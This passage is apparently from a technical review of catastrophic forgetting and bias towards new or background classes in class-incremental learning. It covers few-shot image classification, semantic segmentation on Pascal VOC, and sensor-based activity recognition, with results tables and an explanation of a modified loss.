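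This gives a cosine of 0.65 for five images, 0.69 for 20 and 0.71 for 500. A class with five images therefore scores lower on its own images, which can more easily be misclassified as a base class. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy also rose with more images per new class and levelled off at around 20.

The gap between 71.5% and 28.8% isn't all bias, though. Features trained on other birds may also fail to separate the new species from each other. The evidence for the direction of the bias comes from examples on Mini-ImageNet, where the network tended to assign images of new classes to base classes, such as labelling a wok as a cocktail shaker.

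Zhou and colleagues propose LIMIT, which splits the base classes into practice sequences of few-shot tasks. It uses these to train the features and a module that adjusts the weight vectors for each test image. On CUB-200, LIMIT reached 41.8% accuracy on later classes and 73.6% on base classes, an increase on both. An offset in favour of later classes can't raise accuracy on the base classes, because it only moves predictions away from them, so LIMIT must have improved more than the balance between the two groups.

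### Segmentation and the background class

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2022) uses Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class for everything else. The network learned 15 object classes first and the other five, including sheep and train, in a second task.

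In the second task, the labels mark only the five new classes. If a photograph shows a person beside a sheep, the person's pixels have the label "background", although the network has already learned to recognise people. Training then raises the background score on the very pixels where the network should predict a person. This change in what the background contains is called background shift. To measure its effect, Kalb and Beyerer compared three settings:

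- Overlapped: the images can contain past, current and future classes, and everything outside the current task counts as background.
- Disjoint: the images contain no future classes, but old classes still appear as background.
- Full disjoint: the images contain no objects from any other task.

They scored each class by its intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Each cell below gives the average score, in percent, for the old classes (including background), then for the five new ones. Replay used 20 stored examples per class.

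| Method | Overlapped | Disjoint | Full disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.5 / 22.2 | 4.6 / 23.0 | 5.1 / 16.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 23.8 / 11.8 | 28.1 / 10.1 | 35.2 / 10.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 45.8 / 28.2 | 44.4 / 25.4 | 35.9 / 12.6 |
| Replay | 41.3 / 31.5 | 42.2 / 29.1 | 48.2 / 28.8 |
| Joint training | 55.7 / 47.6 | 55.7 / 47.6 | 55.7 / 47.6 |

In the disjoint setting, the confusion matrix for fine-tuning showed a severe bias towards both the background and the new classes. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was biased mainly towards the background, and less so towards a few new classes. Replay and Learning without Forgetting reduced both biases. In the full disjoint setting, the bias towards the background was much weaker, but the network confused old and new classes more.

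The errors also depended on whether an old class resembled a new one. The network labeled buses, cars and boats as train, and cows and horses as sheep, while it mostly labeled old classes without a similar new class as background. A task-level offset can't describe this pattern, because the errors go to only some of the new classes.

The last layer's bias terms largely matched the matrices. They were higher for the background and the new classes with every method except Learning without Forgetting in the disjoint setting. When the old classes disappeared from the images, Learning without Forgetting also had higher bias terms and developed a strong bias towards some new classes. Distillation works much like replay in the other two settings because the new images contain old objects.

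Kalb and Beyerer also located the damage within the network. They fed the second network's activations at each layer into the remaining layers of the first. With a weight penalty similar to EWC, the first network still recognised people and horses from layer 17 activations, but predicted background from layer 18 activations. The information was therefore still present late in the network. They also froze the encoder, which computes the features, and retrained the later layers on all classes. This raised the overall score in the disjoint setting from 9.0% to 27.9% for fine-tuning and from 23.8% to 35.1% for EWC. Joint training scored 53.8%, so better late layers would close only part of the gap.

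A change to the loss removes much of the background bias. For a pixel with the label "background", it adds the probabilities of the background and all old classes:

$$\hat q_{\text{background}} = q_{\text{background}} + \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{old}} q_k .$$

Suppose a pixel shows a person but is labelled background, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.1 for background, 0.7 for person and 0.2 for sheep. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, which pushes the network away from the right answer. The new loss adds the probabilities of background and person, giving $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, so it penalizes only the probability of sheep. In the disjoint setting, the new loss raised EWC's score on old classes from 28.1% to 48.2%, but on new classes only from 10.1% to 11.6%. It also increased the confusion between similar old and new classes, which suggests that the background had been hiding some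 of that confusion.

Kalb and Beyerer used a small network without pre-training, partly because this exaggerates forgetting. In other networks, these effects are therefore more likely to have the same direction than the same size.

### Activity recognition from sensors

*Continual Learning in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Jha, Schiemer and colleagues, 2021) compared ten methods on eight datasets, some from motion sensors worn on the body and others from switches and motion detectors in homes. Each task added two activities, such as running or preparing a meal. Methods with replay stored six examples per old class. The results are averages over 30 task orders.

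Without replay, Learning without Forgetting and two weight penalties had average micro-F1 scores between 9.9% and 11.5%, barely above fine-tuning (9.5%) and far below joint training (about 89%). Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every item has one label. Accuracy stayed high on the newest activities but was close to zero on old ones, as we would expect from a strong recency bias.

Replay with distillation, as in iCaRL, reached 63.4%. BiC and weight aligning, which also correct for imbalance, averaged 69.9% and 73.9%. Jha and colleagues also report that replay methods designed to correct imbalance learned new classes less well, as usually happens when a method lowers the scores of new classes. They mention larger weight vectors and bias terms for new classes as a reason for the corrections, but they compare accuracy and don't measure the weights.

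The eight datasets differ greatly in size, so they allow a rough test of the class-frequency account. The second column below shows the average number of training examples per class divided by six, the number stored per class.

| Data | New examples per stored example | iCaRL | Weight aligning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA | 8 | 76.8% | 79.9% | 3.1 |
| WS | 12 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 0.4 |
| DSADS | 56 | 59.5% | 61.0% | 1.5 |
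| PAMAP2 | 71 | 71.5% | 79.4% | 7.9 |
| HAPT | 106 | 73.0% | 79.8% | 6.8 |
| TWOR | 153 | 49.8% | 61.1% | 11.3 |
| MILAN | 160 | 34.5% | 59.8% | 25.2 |
| ARUBA | 756 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 27.9 |

The gain from weight aligning generally rises with the imbalance between new and stored examples. This supports class frequency as an explanation for the bias outside image data, but the datasets also differ in their sensors and activities. On ARUBA, iCaRL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across task orders, probably in part because a few activities make up most of the data. If a common activity comes early, the model keeps only six examples of it, and mislabelling it later greatly lowers accuracy.

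### What sets the direction and size of the bias

The segmentation experiments show most clearly how the contents of the new data affect the bias. With Learning without Forgetting, removing old objects from the new images was enough to create a strong bias towards some new classes. When old objects did appear but were labelled as background, predictions shifted towards background unless the loss allowed for old classes among the background pixels.

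A similar effect occurs when language models learn to find names in text. Words that don't belong to a current class are labelled "Other", and Zheng and colleagues treat these words as a kind of old example. On OntoNotes5, a set of texts with labelled names, an ordinary last layer scored 67.0% and a cosine layer 29.1%, with the model and the old weight vectors frozen after warm-up. On CLINC150, which has no "Other" label, the cosine layer did far better than the ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a cosine layer can't learn how common each class is, but they didn't test this.

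The direction of the bias also depends on which weights continue to train. Freezing the features alone left the language model's accuracy at 6.1%, while freezing the old weight vectors helped greatly. The two clear cases of bias towards the first classes, Decoupled-Cosine and the frozen network of Rebuffi and colleagues, kept both the features and the old weight vectors fixed. This reversal probably requires fixing both, but the language model with an ordinary last layer shows that doing so isn't sufficient, because the scores of new classes can still grow too high.

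The factors that determine the size of the bias are less certain. The sensor data suggest that it grows with the ratio of new examples to stored ones. The results with pre-trained networks suggest that when the features are good, more of the error is in the last layer, where it is easier to correct. Both conclusions come from comparing different data or methods. A direct test would vary only the number of stored examples, or only the pre-training, and count how many items from old classes the network assigns to new ones.
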